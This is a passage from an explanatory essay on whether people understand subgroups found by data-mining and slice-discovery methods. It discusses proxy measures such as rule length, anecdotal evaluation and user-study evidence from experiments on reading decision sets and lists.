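# Testing with user studies whether people understand machine-discovered subgroups

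## What machine-discovered subgroups are, and how their readability is usually defended

Subgroup discovery is a family of data-mining methods that search a dataset for groups of cases in which some outcome differs from its level in the whole dataset. A hospital might look for groups of patients who come back unusually often after discharge, and an engineer might look for groups of photographs on which an image classifier fails. Willi Klösgen and Stefan Wrobel introduced the task in the 1990s, and researchers have since applied it in chemistry, medicine and the social sciences. The algorithm returns each group with a description that a person is supposed to read and use.

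Researchers in the field call their results interpretable, human-readable or understandable. This is a claim about people, and a user study can test it by giving the descriptions to people who had no part in building the method and recording what they can do with them. Researchers often defend the claim instead by pointing to how short the descriptions are, or by showing a handful of results and explaining what each one means.

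### How an algorithm finds and scores a subgroup

The method starts from a table in which each row is a case, such as one hospital stay. Most columns are features, such as the patient's age or the weekday of discharge, and one column holds the outcome, such as readmission. A subgroup is a subset of cases that an algorithm picks out because their outcomes differ from those of the rest. People see a subgroup as a description, most often a list of conditions joined by AND. The cases that belong to the subgroup are its members.

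Many papers use one word for both a subgroup's description and its members. The difference matters to a reader because the same members can have several descriptions, and a nurse, for example, might understand one but not another. *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions* (Bach, 2024) presents an algorithm that takes one description and searches for another that uses different features but picks out nearly the same cases.

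The search ranks candidates by a quality score. A popular choice is weighted relative accuracy:

weighted relative accuracy = (share of all cases covered) × (outcome rate inside the subgroup − overall outcome rate)

In an invented example, a hospital has records of 10,000 stays, of which 12% ended in readmission. The search returns the description "aged 70 or over AND discharged on a Friday AND lives alone". It covers 400 stays, and 30% of those ended in readmission. The share covered is 0.04 and the difference in rates is 0.18, so the score is 0.04 × 0.18 = 0.0072.

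At the overall rate of 12%, 400 stays would include 48 readmissions. The subgroup's 400 stays included 120, or 72 more, and dividing 72 by all 10,000 stays gives the score of 0.0072. The highest possible score in this hospital is 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.106, which a subgroup would reach only if it contained every readmission and no other stays.

The formula includes the share covered because small groups can show extreme rates by chance. A single stay that ended in readmission is a subgroup with a rate of 100%, but nobody can learn anything from it. How much weight to give size is a choice, however. In the same invented example, suppose that without the Friday condition the description covers 1,500 stays with a readmission rate of 20%. The score rises to 0.15 × 0.08 = 0.012, so the broader description ranks higher. Arab, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Subgroup Discovery in Unstructured Data*,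 use a more general score that raises the share covered to a power the analyst chooses. With their own setting of 0.5, the description with the Friday condition ranks higher, scoring 0.036 against 0.031 for the broader one. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, object to using any single score because it fixes one trade-off between size and deviation. They instead look for the most deviating subgroup at each minimum size.

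The number of candidate subgroups grows quickly as conditions are combined. If a table offers 200 possible conditions, there are about 1.3 million ways to join three of them. Some algorithms search exhaustively, but a common shortcut is beam search. It starts from the empty description, which covers every case, tries adding each condition, keeps only the best few results, and repeats until the descriptions reach a set length. Newer methods improve the cut-off values in the conditions step by step, as in training a neural network.

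With so many candidates, some will score well by luck. To guard against this, Al Rahwanji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics*, shuffle the outcomes among the cases, rerun the whole search on the shuffled data many times, and check that the real subgroup stands out more than those found in the shuffled data.

None of this involves a reader. If the hospital's database used codes as column names, the description would be "F17 ≥ 70 AND F52 = 5 AND F08 = 1", but it would still cover the same 400 stays, score the same 0.0072 and pass the same test against chance.

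### A rule, a gallery or a sentence

The hospital description is a rule, the traditional way to describe a subgroup. In *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, Xu and Vreeken (2026) give an example of an interpretable rule that combines three conditions: age between 36 and 63, cholesterol between 235 and 500, and maximum heart rate between 156 and 193. Such a rule specifies exactly who belongs to the subgroup, but it requires data with meaningful columns, which photographs lack. A photograph's raw features are the brightness values of single pixels, and as Arab and colleagues point out, a property such as age affects the whole face and is not located in any particular pixel.

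For images and texts, researchers mostly use other forms of description, and much of this work concerns slices. A slice is a subgroup on which a machine-learning model makes unusually many errors, so the outcome in the table is the model's error. Slice discovery is the automatic search for slices. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* explains the procedure through Domino, a method from 2022. A neural network first converts each image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images with similar content get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then looks for regions of this numerical space where the model's errors are concentrated.

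The method outputs a cluster, which is an unnamed list of images. One way to present it is to show a gallery of its images. Stanford AI Lab ran Domino on ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and displayed the top six images of each cluster, or "slice", for the category "car". One gallery held photographs taken from inside cars and another held racing cars, though each full slice contained dozens of images. The viewer has to work out what the displayed images share and trust that the rest share it too.

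The other way to describe a subgroup is with a phrase or sentence. Domino's network places phrases in the same numerical space as images, so the method can look up the phrase nearest to the cluster. Other methods have a language model write the description. For the hospital subgroup, a model might write "older patients living alone who go home just before the weekend". This is easier to read than the rule, but unlike the rule, it leaves unclear whether the subgroup includes a 68-year-old or a patient discharged on a Thursday.

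Stanford AI Lab acknowledges that a slice may not match any concept an expert would recognise, and that even when it does, people may struggle to spot what its members have in common. Researchers had traditionally judged slice discovery methods by displaying a few slices and asking whether they "make sense". Stanford AI Lab instead used a test with a right answer. They trained 1,235 classifiers to do badly on slices chosen beforehand, then counted how often their method, Domino, found those slices. Domino found 36% of them, and the phrase it produced exactly matched the slice's name in 35% of settings. This is a real advance on judging by eye, but it compares the algorithm's output with a label and doesn't measure how many people would arrive at that label from the displayed examples.

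### Short rules as a stand-in for readable ones

Researchers usually defend the readability of rules by saying that the rules are short. Rule length is a proxy measure, which means it stands in for understandability and can be computed without testing people. For example, *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (Chiu, 2025) presents an algorithm that looks for people who benefit more than average from a treatment and describes them with rule sets of the form "(A AND B) OR C". Chiu states that more parsimonious rule sets are generally more interpretable, defines a rule set's complexity as its total number of conditions, and caps both that total and the length of each rule.

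The tests use simulated data and records from 7,830 applicants to Job Corps, an American job-training programme. In one simulation, Chiu checked the rules against the equation that generated the data and found that 58 of the 69 combinations of variables in the rules corresponded to real interactions. This is good evidence that the algorithm finds real interactions. Nobody read the rules as part of the evaluation, so only the caps support the word "interpretable" in the title.

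In *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, which addresses the neighbouring problem of classifying every case by rules, Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) observe that many recent papers define interpretability as having shorter or fewer rules. They think this definition is incomplete. In their comparison, the rules from two established algorithms covered on average only 35% and 31% of the test cases, and all the other cases received a default answer with no reason given. They therefore add coverage, which is also computed from the data, as a measure of interpretability alongside limits on the number and length of rules.

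Bach likewise limits the number of features in a description and says that this increases interpretability, though it may lower subgroup quality. The experiments evaluate running time and subgroup quality on 27 datasets. They also support short descriptions for a reason unrelated to readability, since descriptions with few features scored nearly as well as unrestricted ones and overfit less, meaning they were less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

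Researchers use "readable" both for rules cut to a few conditions and for rules deliberately left long. Al Rahwanji and colleagues describe their output as "human-readable" but do not trim it by default. When several features pick out the same patients, they prefer to let the user decide which are informative, and they offer trimming as an option.

Insisting on a single short rule can also mean missing the best subgroup. For data that divide into regions within which the outcome behaves uniformly, Yang and colleagues proved that the most deviating subgroup above a given size can always be made up of several whole regions plus at most part of one more. If each region needs its own rule, the best subgroup is a list of rules joined by OR, and a method that allows only one conjunction will in general miss it. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how much harder the list is to understand,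 which the proof does not measure.

Length is a reasonable proxy for readability, since people can hold only so much in mind and a rule with forty conditions would be too much for most readers. But it ignores how the conditions are worded. The hospital rule has three conditions whether it is written in plain words or in database codes, so a length count treats the two versions alike. In a taxonomy that many later papers adopt, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim accept proxy measures but hold that they work best once user studies have shown that people can interpret the kind of model being measured. For rules, such studies would have people try to apply longer and shorter ones.

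### When the authors are the readers

Arab and colleagues take a different approach and ask directly whether the subgroups are "human-understandable". This is one of their paper's two research questions, and they try to answer it in a section on understandability.

The data are 202,599 photographs of faces from a public collection called CelebA, and the outcome is whether a face is labelled "attractive", as 51.3% are. The features come from a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called latents, and rebuilds the image from them. Each latent is sorted into low, middle and high, and beam search then finds conjunctions of these levels. The top-ranked conjunction, "latent 40 is low AND latent 78 is high", covers 5,428 faces, of which 85.9% are labelled "attractive".

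This rule has only two conditions, but nobody could understand it as it stands. To interpret it, the authors changed one latent at a time, had the network redraw the face, and looked at what happened. Latent 40 seemed to them to control hair length and latent 78 skin colour. They therefore read the subgroup as people with long hair and lighter skin, and suggested that such findings might expose the biases of whoever had labelled the photographs. They read the second-best subgroup as people with longer hair and a narrower jaw, but admitted that its second latent also affected eye size.

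The authors applied this procedure to the ten subgroups that the search returned and concluded that they had anecdotal evidence that the subgroups were understandable. This was an anecdotal evaluation, meaning that support for the claim rests on a few examples the authors chose and interpreted themselves. They left a more systematic investigation, including a user study, to future work.

All ten subgroups contain the condition that latent 40 is low. If "long hair" is the wrong name for it, all ten readings are wrong, so the evidence is weaker than ten subgroups would suggest. Another viewer of the same redrawn faces might have said that they became more feminine, and nothing in the procedure would show which viewer was right.

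Later methods reduce such guesswork but don't eliminate it. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model that predicts named concepts, such as "medium size" or "blonde hair", before it predicts the category. It clusters the model's errors by these concepts and labels each slice with the concepts that contributed most to forming it, so the method itself supplies the names. On four benchmarks with known slices, an average of between 78% and 100% of the ten images most typical of a discovered slice belonged to the known slice it matched, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino on the same models.

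Some of the slices that Konforti and colleagues found match no known group, so there is no right answer to compare them with. The researchers evaluate these slices only qualitatively, by showing examples and explaining them. They explain one slice as land birds that the model misclassifies as water birds because it gets their size wrong. The explanation is persuasive, and the dataset supports it: about 94% of the birds labelled as medium-sized are water birds. But finding unknown slices is the reason to run a discovery method, and here the researchers again do the interpreting that a reader would have to do.

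### How often researchers test with other people

Two surveys have counted how often this happens in explainable AI, the wider field that tries to help people understand how AI models work. Their headline figures differ greatly.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviews 312 papers that introduced a method for explaining a machine-learning model. They were drawn from 606 papers at twelve leading computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020 whose titles contained a word beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". Judging by their main text, 33% of the 312 offered only anecdotal evidence, 58% included some quantitative evaluation, and 22% reported a user study, with some papers in both of the last two groups. Only 23% of the user studies involved experts in the field of application, or roughly 16 of the 312 papers.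 The share relying on anecdotes alone fell over the period, while the share with a user study stayed at around 20%.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched much more broadly in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers in Scopus, a large database of publications, whose titles or abstracts used terms such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". Of these, 253 also had a phrase in the title or abstract suggesting human involvement, such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They read those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found a human study of some kind in 128. The title's figure comes from dividing 128 by 18,254, which gives 0.7%.

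Most of the gap comes from what each team read. Nauta and colleagues opened every paper in their denominator. Suh and colleagues opened 253 and in effect counted the other 18,001 as having no human study. If a paper reported a test on people but its abstract did not say so in one of the expected phrases, they counted it as untested. Those phrases paired "human" or "user" with words such as "test", "trial", "feedback" and "interview", but not with "study", so the search would miss an abstract that mentions only a "user study".

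The two shares also have different denominators. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduce a method, from conferences with demanding reviewers. Suh and colleagues' 18,254 papers include any that mention explainable AI in the title or abstract, and some of those only use explanations as a tool for scientific work. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search needs refining, but argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. That is a fair point, but 0.7% is still best treated as a lower bound. For papers that propose a new method, one in five is the better estimate, at least up to 2020.

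The number of user studies is also a poor guide to their quality. Of the 128 papers in which Suh and colleagues found a user study, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many simply asked participants whether they thought the output was explainable.

Neither survey is about subgroup discovery, so the share of subgroup-discovery papers that test their descriptions on people could be higher or lower than either figure. Nauta and colleagues mostly reviewed methods that explain single predictions, typically by scoring how much each feature mattered. Suh and colleagues did not break their papers down by type of method.

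## What it means to understand a subgroup

In the simplest user study, researchers ask participants whether they find a description understandable. A participant who says yes might mean that she could apply the description to a new patient, repeat it to a colleague, or decide how to act on it. A person can have one of these abilities without the others, so researchers have to choose which to test, and the result supports a claim about that ability only.

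### Five abilities and a question for each

*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) proposes treating understanding as a set of abilities, partly because researchers can test what people do more easily than inspect a mental state. It lists six abilities for AI systems: recognising what an output refers to, assessing whether the output is adequate, predicting what the system will do, intervening to change the result, explaining how the system works, and designing a system.

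A subgroup is a finding about data, so its readers need to know how much they can conclude from it. Five abilities matter most for understanding one. The table gives a question to test each ability, using the hospital description "aged 70 or over AND discharged on a Friday AND lives alone". This description covers 400 of 10,000 stays, and 30% of those ended in readmission, compared with 12% of all stays.

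| Ability | Test question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting: deciding whether a new case belongs | A man of 74 goes home on a Friday to the flat he shares with his daughter. Does his stay belong to the subgroup? | No. He meets two of the conditions, and the rule requires all three. |
| Restating: putting the description in other words without changing it | Which means the same as the description? (a) Patients over 70 who live alone and went home on a Friday. (b) Patients of at least 70 who live alone and went home on a Friday. (c) Patients who are at least 70, or live alone, or went home on a Friday. | (b). Version (a) leaves out 70-year-olds, and (c) lets in anyone who meets a single condition. |
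| Changing: saying what would move a case in or out | A woman of 82 who lives alone is due to go home on Friday. What is the least that would have to change for her stay to fall outside the subgroup? | One condition. She could go home on another day, or she could stop living alone. |
| Reading the claim: knowing what the finding says about the group | Which statement follows from the finding? (a) A patient who fits the description will probably come back. (b) Patients who fit it came back more often than patients in general. (c) Sending these patients home on another day would reduce readmissions. | (b). Of the 400 stays, 280 did not end in readmission, so (a) is wrong. Statement (c) is about a cause, and the finding is only an association. |
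| Acting: choosing a suitable response | Over the next 10,000 stays, a nurse has time for 400 follow-up calls. A call prevents one readmission in six, whoever receives it. Should she phone the patients who fit the description or 400 picked at random? | Those who fit. At past rates she would prevent about 20 readmissions, against about 8. |

The question about acting has a definite answer only because it includes two facts missing from the description, that calls work and that they work equally well for everyone. If calls hardly helped people who live alone, the answer could change.

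It is easy to confuse changing whether a case belongs to a subgroup with reading the claim about that subgroup. Moving the 82-year-old's discharge from Friday to Monday takes her stay out of the subgroup, but it may do nothing for her health. If wards tend to send sicker patients home on Fridays, for example, those patients would be just as sick if they went home on Monday instead.

Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, make a broader distinction between comprehension, or "knowing that", and enabledness, or "knowing how". In one of their examples, a beginner may know that a short computer program prints the song "99 Bottles" but be unable to make it start at 77, let alone correct the line where it prints "1 bottles". In the hospital example, restating and reading the claim are mostly knowing that, while sorting, changing and acting are knowing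 how. Buschmeier and colleagues think that each kind depends on the other, since complex actions usually require some comprehension. The nurse, for instance, can't choose whom to phone without knowing the two readmission rates.

Some definitions require much less. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), which builds on Speith and colleagues' approach, counts people as understanding something if they have "one or several" of the relevant abilities. Under that definition, a nurse who can only restate the hospital rule understands it. It is more useful to start from the purpose and ask which ability it requires, as Speith and colleagues themselves suggest.

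A good test also has to rule out memorising. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) gives the example of a student who learns a textbook by heart, passes the exam and then fails on related problems. The sorting question therefore describes a new patient, and the restating question offers paraphrases.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, give a philosophical reason for preferring unfamiliar test cases. They argue that people use the concept of understanding to identify whom they can rely on when conditions change. In their view, understanding is a matter of how someone's mind is organised, distinct from the competence it produces. If they are right, a test score is evidence of understanding but does not define it. The evidence is stronger when the questions differ from anything the participant has practised.

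### How the abilities come apart

A nurse could correctly answer any number of questions about which new patients belong to the subgroup while believing that everyone in it will be readmitted. Sorting patients requires only the rule's three conditions, which don't include the readmission rate. But she would have been wrong about 280 of the 400 stays, and she might keep patients in hospital unnecessarily. She might also conclude that these patients are the hospital's main problem, when they account for only 120 of its 1,200 readmissions.

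Another reader looks through the records of the 400 stays and calls them "older people sent home for the weekend with nobody to look after them". That's a good name, and a researcher who compared it with the rule would probably accept it. But the reader knows what a typical member is like without knowing exactly who belongs, so she can only guess whether the group includes a man of 69, or a woman who went home on the Thursday before a public holiday.

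How much this matters depends on the task. Her name for the group is enough to start a discussion about weekend care, but not to draw up a list of people to phone. A phrase doesn't settle borderline cases for any reader, so a sorting score depends on the form of the description as well as on the reader.

The third case is real. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a conference tutorial by Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017), describes a project that built models to predict which patients would die. The project produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk from pneumonia. According to the tutorial, doctors consider these patients high-risk and treat them aggressively, so fewer of them die.

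A doctor who reads this rule can apply it, restate it and say what it claims. She can accept that asthmatic patients died less often and still reject the rule as a guide to who needs less care. She is right to reject it, because following it would remove the treatment that kept those patients alive. A questionnaire that asked how far she believed the rule, or whether she would follow it, would give her a low score for understanding even though she understands it. The programmer who built the model might be able to explain how it arrived at the rule but see nothing wrong with it. Speith and colleagues make the general point that someone who can explain an output but doesn't know the field may be unable to judge whether the output is appropriate.

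There is some experimental evidence that performance differs between abilities. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, tested people on classification trees, which are flowcharts that assign a case to a category through a series of questions. Each path through a tree joins conditions with AND, as the hospital rule does. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammal and fish, and the participants were data-mining experts, students and other computing specialists. Sixty-nine people did the classifying task, and 52 of them did the rest:

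| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% |
| Check whether a statement agrees with the tree | 96.0% |
| Say which of an animal's properties would have to change, stay the same or not matter for it to land in a given other class | 87.7% |
| Find the property that makes a few members of a class unusual, such as a bird's inability to fly | 72.8% |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a guesser would get the yes-or-no question of whether a statement is correct right half the time, while the question about changes requires several correct entries. Comparing experts with students is more informative, because both groups answered the same questions. They did equally well at checking statements, but the experts scored 89% at finding the unusual property and the students 64%. A study that used only the checking task would have missed this difference. No task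 required participants to judge how strong a claim the tree supported or what anyone should do about it.

### Three levels of evaluation

Choosing which ability to test leaves open who should take the test and how realistic it should be. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation and argues that researchers should claim no more than the level they used supports.

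Application-grounded evaluation has real users do a real task. In the hospital, discharge nurses would plan follow-up care with or without the subgroup descriptions, and researchers would compare how many patients came back. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend also comparing the descriptions with explanations written by people, which here might be a senior nurse's rule of thumb. If the descriptions do better, the researchers can say that the descriptions help these nurses with this job. They can't yet say why, because the nurses might have phoned everyone on a printed list without understanding what the patients had in common.

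Human-grounded evaluation also uses people, often laypeople, but gives them a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three such tasks. In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, which for a subgroup amounts to sorting. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change to get a different output, which corresponds to changing. In the third, they choose the better of two explanations, but people may prefer a description they have misread.

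None of these tasks tests whether a reader understands the claim made about a subgroup. Doshi-Velez and Kim were thinking of models that give an output for each case, and a reader who can reproduce that output has understood most of the information the model gives about the case. A subgroup comes with a rate, which a reader can fail to understand even while answering every membership question correctly. A study of subgroups therefore also needs questions about the rate.

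Success at this level shows that people like the participants can do the tested task with similar descriptions. If students sort invented patients correctly, a researcher can claim that students can apply such rules. It is still unknown whether nurses would prevent more readmissions by using these rules.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and relies on proxy measures such as rule length. On its own, it shows only that one description scores better than another on the proxy, so Doshi-Velez and Kim prefer user studies to come first. They also accept proxies when a method is too immature for a user study or when experimenting on people would be unethical.

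An example from Queloz and Beckmann shows why the earlier experiment matters for length. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's astronomical observations to three laws, which helped people understand the planets better. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's records by copying them out in shorthand, but nobody would have learned anything about the planets from that. Rewriting the hospital rule in database codes likewise makes it shorter without helping anyone understand more.

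Some researchers doubt that tests on people deserve the higher rank. Nauta and colleagues collect their objections that results from user studies are rarely replicable or even comparable, and that participants favour simple explanations that match their expectations over ones that reflect what the model does. The point about expectations is a strong objection to asking participants which explanation they prefer. It is much weaker against questions that ask them to sort patients by a rule, since a patient either meets the conditions or doesn't, whatever the participant expected. It is somewhat stronger again when the description is a gallery of images, because there may be no agreed answer to what the members share.

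In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) sensibly propose using human evaluation, which they regard as the gold standard, to judge whether an explanation helps people, and computed measures to check whether it is technically correct.

### The argument from anecdote

About a third of the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed used none of the three levels and offered only examples. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe the underlying attitude as "you'll know it when you see it". Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

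1. The examples shown are typical of what the method produces.
2. The authors read the examples as the intended users would.
3. A reading that feels right is right.

The conclusion is that users will understand the subgroups the method finds.

The examples may not be typical, because authors choose them and clear examples make a better paper. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that such cherry-picking can be unintentional. Authors can avoid it by interpreting every subgroup the search returns, as Arab and colleagues did with their ten. But when the description is a gallery of the subgroup's members, as with Domino, they still have to choose which few to show.

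Choosing the images by formula doesn't guarantee typical ones either. Leavitt and Morcos repeat Huszár's example of an artificial neuron that responds to images of random noise. A program that generates the "optimal" image for this neuron may produce a plain grey square, while the images that excite it look like television static. Anyone who saw only the square would misunderstand what the neuron detects.

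The authors also differ from most readers because they know how the method works, what the dataset contains and what they hope to find. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that developers who evaluate their own systems are prone to confirmation bias. Expertise makes a difference too. When Piltaver and colleagues asked what would have to change about an animal to put it in another class, experts were right 96% of the time and students 83%.

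Users sometimes understand a subgroup better than the authors do. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention that a clinician may think of autism and ADHD together as developmental disorders. A subgroup whose members have one or the other might look like a random mixture to a programmer but like a single familiar group to the clinician. So authors who rely on their own reading of a subgroup can overestimate or underestimate how well users will understand it.

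Images pose a further difficulty. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) argues that any visualisation of a machine-learning model already involves interpretation before a viewer looks at it. Arab and colleagues' redrawn faces fit this description, and viewers might have understood the same subgroup differently if it had been pictured another way.

The weakest of the three premises is that a reading is right if it feels right. Leavitt and Morcos warn that a striking image can make people feel strongly that they understand, whether or not their understanding is accurate. They compare inspecting such images to taking a Rorschach test, in which people see their own ideas in inkblots.

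Even a careful reader may be unable to choose between two interpretations of a subgroup. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training data include no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. One of its artificial neurons is active whenever a sentence is about a doctor. The neuron could represent either doctors or men, since both interpretations fit every example in the data. Only the first would mean that the model infers a person's gender from their profession. More examples of the same kind could make a reader more confident in either interpretation, but wouldn't help them decide between the two.

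A reading that feels wrong may be correct. Dembinsky and colleagues note that when an explanation looks odd, people can't tell whether the explanation method failed or correctly exposed a fault in the model. An engineer looking for slices wants to find such faults, but she may discard one because the gallery makes no sense to her.

These objections defeat the general conclusion, but an anecdote about one readable subgroup can still prove that a method is able to produce them, provided that someone has checked the reading. Konforti and colleagues' account of the misclassified land birds comes close to this standard, because the dataset's labels support it.

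Anecdotes are also a good source of hypotheses. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition essential to building understanding, and ask only that researchers turn it into falsifiable statements. Lee and colleagues add that such statements should be replicable and predict new cases. Arab and colleagues' reading of latent 40 as hair length could meet these requirements. If it is correct, photographs of long-haired men should have low values of latent 40, whereas most should not if the latent instead tracks how feminine a face looks. A researcher could settle the question with a few hundred new photographs, but might not have thought to check without the original guess.

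Doshi-Velez and Kim defend authors' own impressions as a reasonable first test of human understanding, since authors are human. If authors can't make sense of their own best examples, there is little point in recruiting participants.

An analyst exploring her own data may need only anecdotes. She is the user, so she doesn't have to guess how users will read the results, and she looks at the same subgroups she plans to use, so they don't have to be typical. She can still be misled by a reading that feels right, but she can check it against the records before she acts. A ward manager who finds the hospital rule in her own database can do this without a user study. But if she posts the rule for the nurses, she no longer knows how its readers will interpret it.

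## Whether people can follow a written rule

A rule is the easiest kind of description to test because it determines the answer for every case, so an experimenter can mark answers without using judgement. Most experiments on reading rules come from classification research, where a model uses several rules to sort all cases into classes. A subgroup needs only one rule, or a few joined by OR, so the tasks in these experiments are mostly harder than understanding a typical subgroup description.

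### Rules in a set and rules in a list

An influential experiment from 2016 compared two ways of putting several rules together. In a decision set, each rule applies by itself. In a decision list, the words "else if" link the rules, so a rule applies only to cases that no earlier rule has caught. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, give an example of a list for diagnosing patients. Slightly simplified, it begins like this:

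1. If the patient has a respiratory illness, smokes and is 50 or over, then lung cancer.
2. Else if the patient is at risk of depression, then depression.
3. Else if the patient's body mass index is above a cut-off and the patient is 60 or over, then diabetes.

Line 3 lists two conditions, but an exact description of the patients it covers also has to exclude everyone covered by lines 1 and 2. For example, a heavy 65-year-old who is at risk of depression never reaches line 3, because line 2 has already applied.

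The researchers recruited 47 students from a data-mining course at Stanford and gave each either a set or a list. Algorithms had learned both from the records of about 150,000 patients with six diseases. Each of ten true-or-false questions gave a few facts about a patient and asked whether the student could be absolutely sure of a diagnosis. For example, knowing that a patient smokes and has a respiratory illness isn't enough to apply the rule in line 1, which also depends on age. Two further questions asked the student to describe in plain language all the patients with a particular disease. Two evaluators marked these descriptions, and the researchers dropped the roughly one in ten on which the evaluators disagreed.

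| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct written descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Average time for a correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Average length of a correct description | 31 words | 121 words |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Average time for a true-or-false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

Students who had the set typically described only one rule when several led to the same disease, or left out a condition. Students who had the list also described only one of several rules, but they made other mistakes that the "else" can lead to. They forgot to exclude patients whom earlier rules already covered, or they described one disease in terms of another, writing for instance that a patient without a lung cancer diagnosis probably has depression.

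Using the same lists, students answered 82% of the true-or-false questions correctly but only 17% of the questions that asked for a description of the disease. Guessing explains part of the gap, since a guesser gets half of the true-or-false questions right. The true-or-false questions are also easier because the student has to check only one patient, whereas a description has to cover every set of conditions under which the list predicts the disease. A study that used only true-or-false questions would have suggested that people cope fairly well with lists.

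The difference in writing time is weaker evidence of a difference in understanding than it seems. The researchers timed only correct descriptions, and if half the students had lists, only about eight of their descriptions were correct. A correct description of a class in a list also has to include the exceptions, so it takes longer to write no matter how well the student understands the list.

A more serious weakness is that the set and the list came from different algorithms and had different content. The set covered all six diseases, but the list had no rule for two rare blood cancers. The set had 12 rules with an average of 3.2 conditions, and the list had 11 rules with a reported average of 8.5. According to the paper, the average for a list includes the conditions in all preceding lines. But by that definition another list in the same comparison, with 32 rules, would average at least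 16.5 conditions, and its reported average is 8.6. It is therefore unclear how many conditions the students with the list had to read. They may have done worse because of the "else", the length, or the particular conditions in their list.

Later researchers have nevertheless cited the result as evidence that sets are easier to understand than lists. A proper test could show people the same list in two forms, as it stands and with every exception written into each line. The expanded version would be an unordered set with the same content, but its rules would be much longer, and people might not find it any easier. Still, the typical mistakes suggest that the "else" accounts for much of the gap, since applying a rule in a set doesn't require remembering the earlier ones.

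Wang (2017), in *Multi-Value Rule Sets*, obtained a similar result with 66 students from a machine-learning class. Each student used models from five algorithms to predict whether two people would default on their credit-card payments. Students were least accurate with an ordered list, which Wang attributes to its "else if" structure. The list had about 15 conditions. Students took longest over two models with about 23 and 35 conditions, but made fewer mistakes with them than with the list. This experiment has the same confound, because the five models differed in content. Wang also treats the other four models as unordered, although Lakkaraju and colleagues classify one of those algorithms as producing lists.

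### What makes a set of rules slow to read

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, avoided the confound by writing the rules themselves and changing one property at a time. Their rules were about aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. In one version the rules linked an alien's situation, such as a rainy day or a grumpy mood, to the foods it would like, and in the other they linked its symptoms to suitable medicines. Participants did three tasks with the rules in view:

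- **Simulation:** choose a food or medicine that suits the alien.
- **Verification:** say whether a proposed food or medicine suits the alien.
- **Counterfactual:** say whether that answer would change if one observation were different, for instance if the alien were anxious instead of hoarse.

The table shows how much time each kind of complexity added, counting only correct answers. Each range covers the food and medicine versions.

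| What the researchers varied | Levels | Estimated extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lines | 2, 5 or 10 | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds per line |
| Number of terms in each line's conclusion | 2 or 5 | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds per term |
| Number of intermediate concepts | 1, 3 or 5 | about 6 seconds per concept |
| How often the relevant conditions recur | 2 to 5 times | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds per recurrence, not statistically significant |

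Going from one intermediate concept to five added more than 20 seconds, and going from two lines to ten added 8 or 9 seconds. After correction for the number of tests, the effect of length was significant only in the medicine version (this is from the paper's table of results; the text has the food version instead).

An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use as a unit. The hospital could define "unsupported" as "aged 70 or over AND lives alone" and then shorten its rule to "unsupported AND discharged on a Friday". In an experiment by Lage and colleagues, people answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled the combination out each time. The researchers had expected the definitions to help, because they shorten the lines. Perhaps reading one long line is quicker than looking up a definition and coming back. But the concepts in the experiment were new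 and arbitrary, and a nurse who has used a word like "frail" for years may not need to look it up.

Accuracy changed much less. None of the kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on it, although participants made more mistakes on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions. The data are still compatible with a small loss of accuracy when conclusions are longer. The estimates imply that someone who answers 90% of questions correctly when conclusions have two terms would answer about 86% correctly when they have five.

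*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a preliminary report on the project, used only the verification task. It also found that new concepts and extra lines mattered more than repetition, but it adds little independent support because it comes from largely the same team and uses nearly the same materials.

### When a slow answer becomes a wrong one

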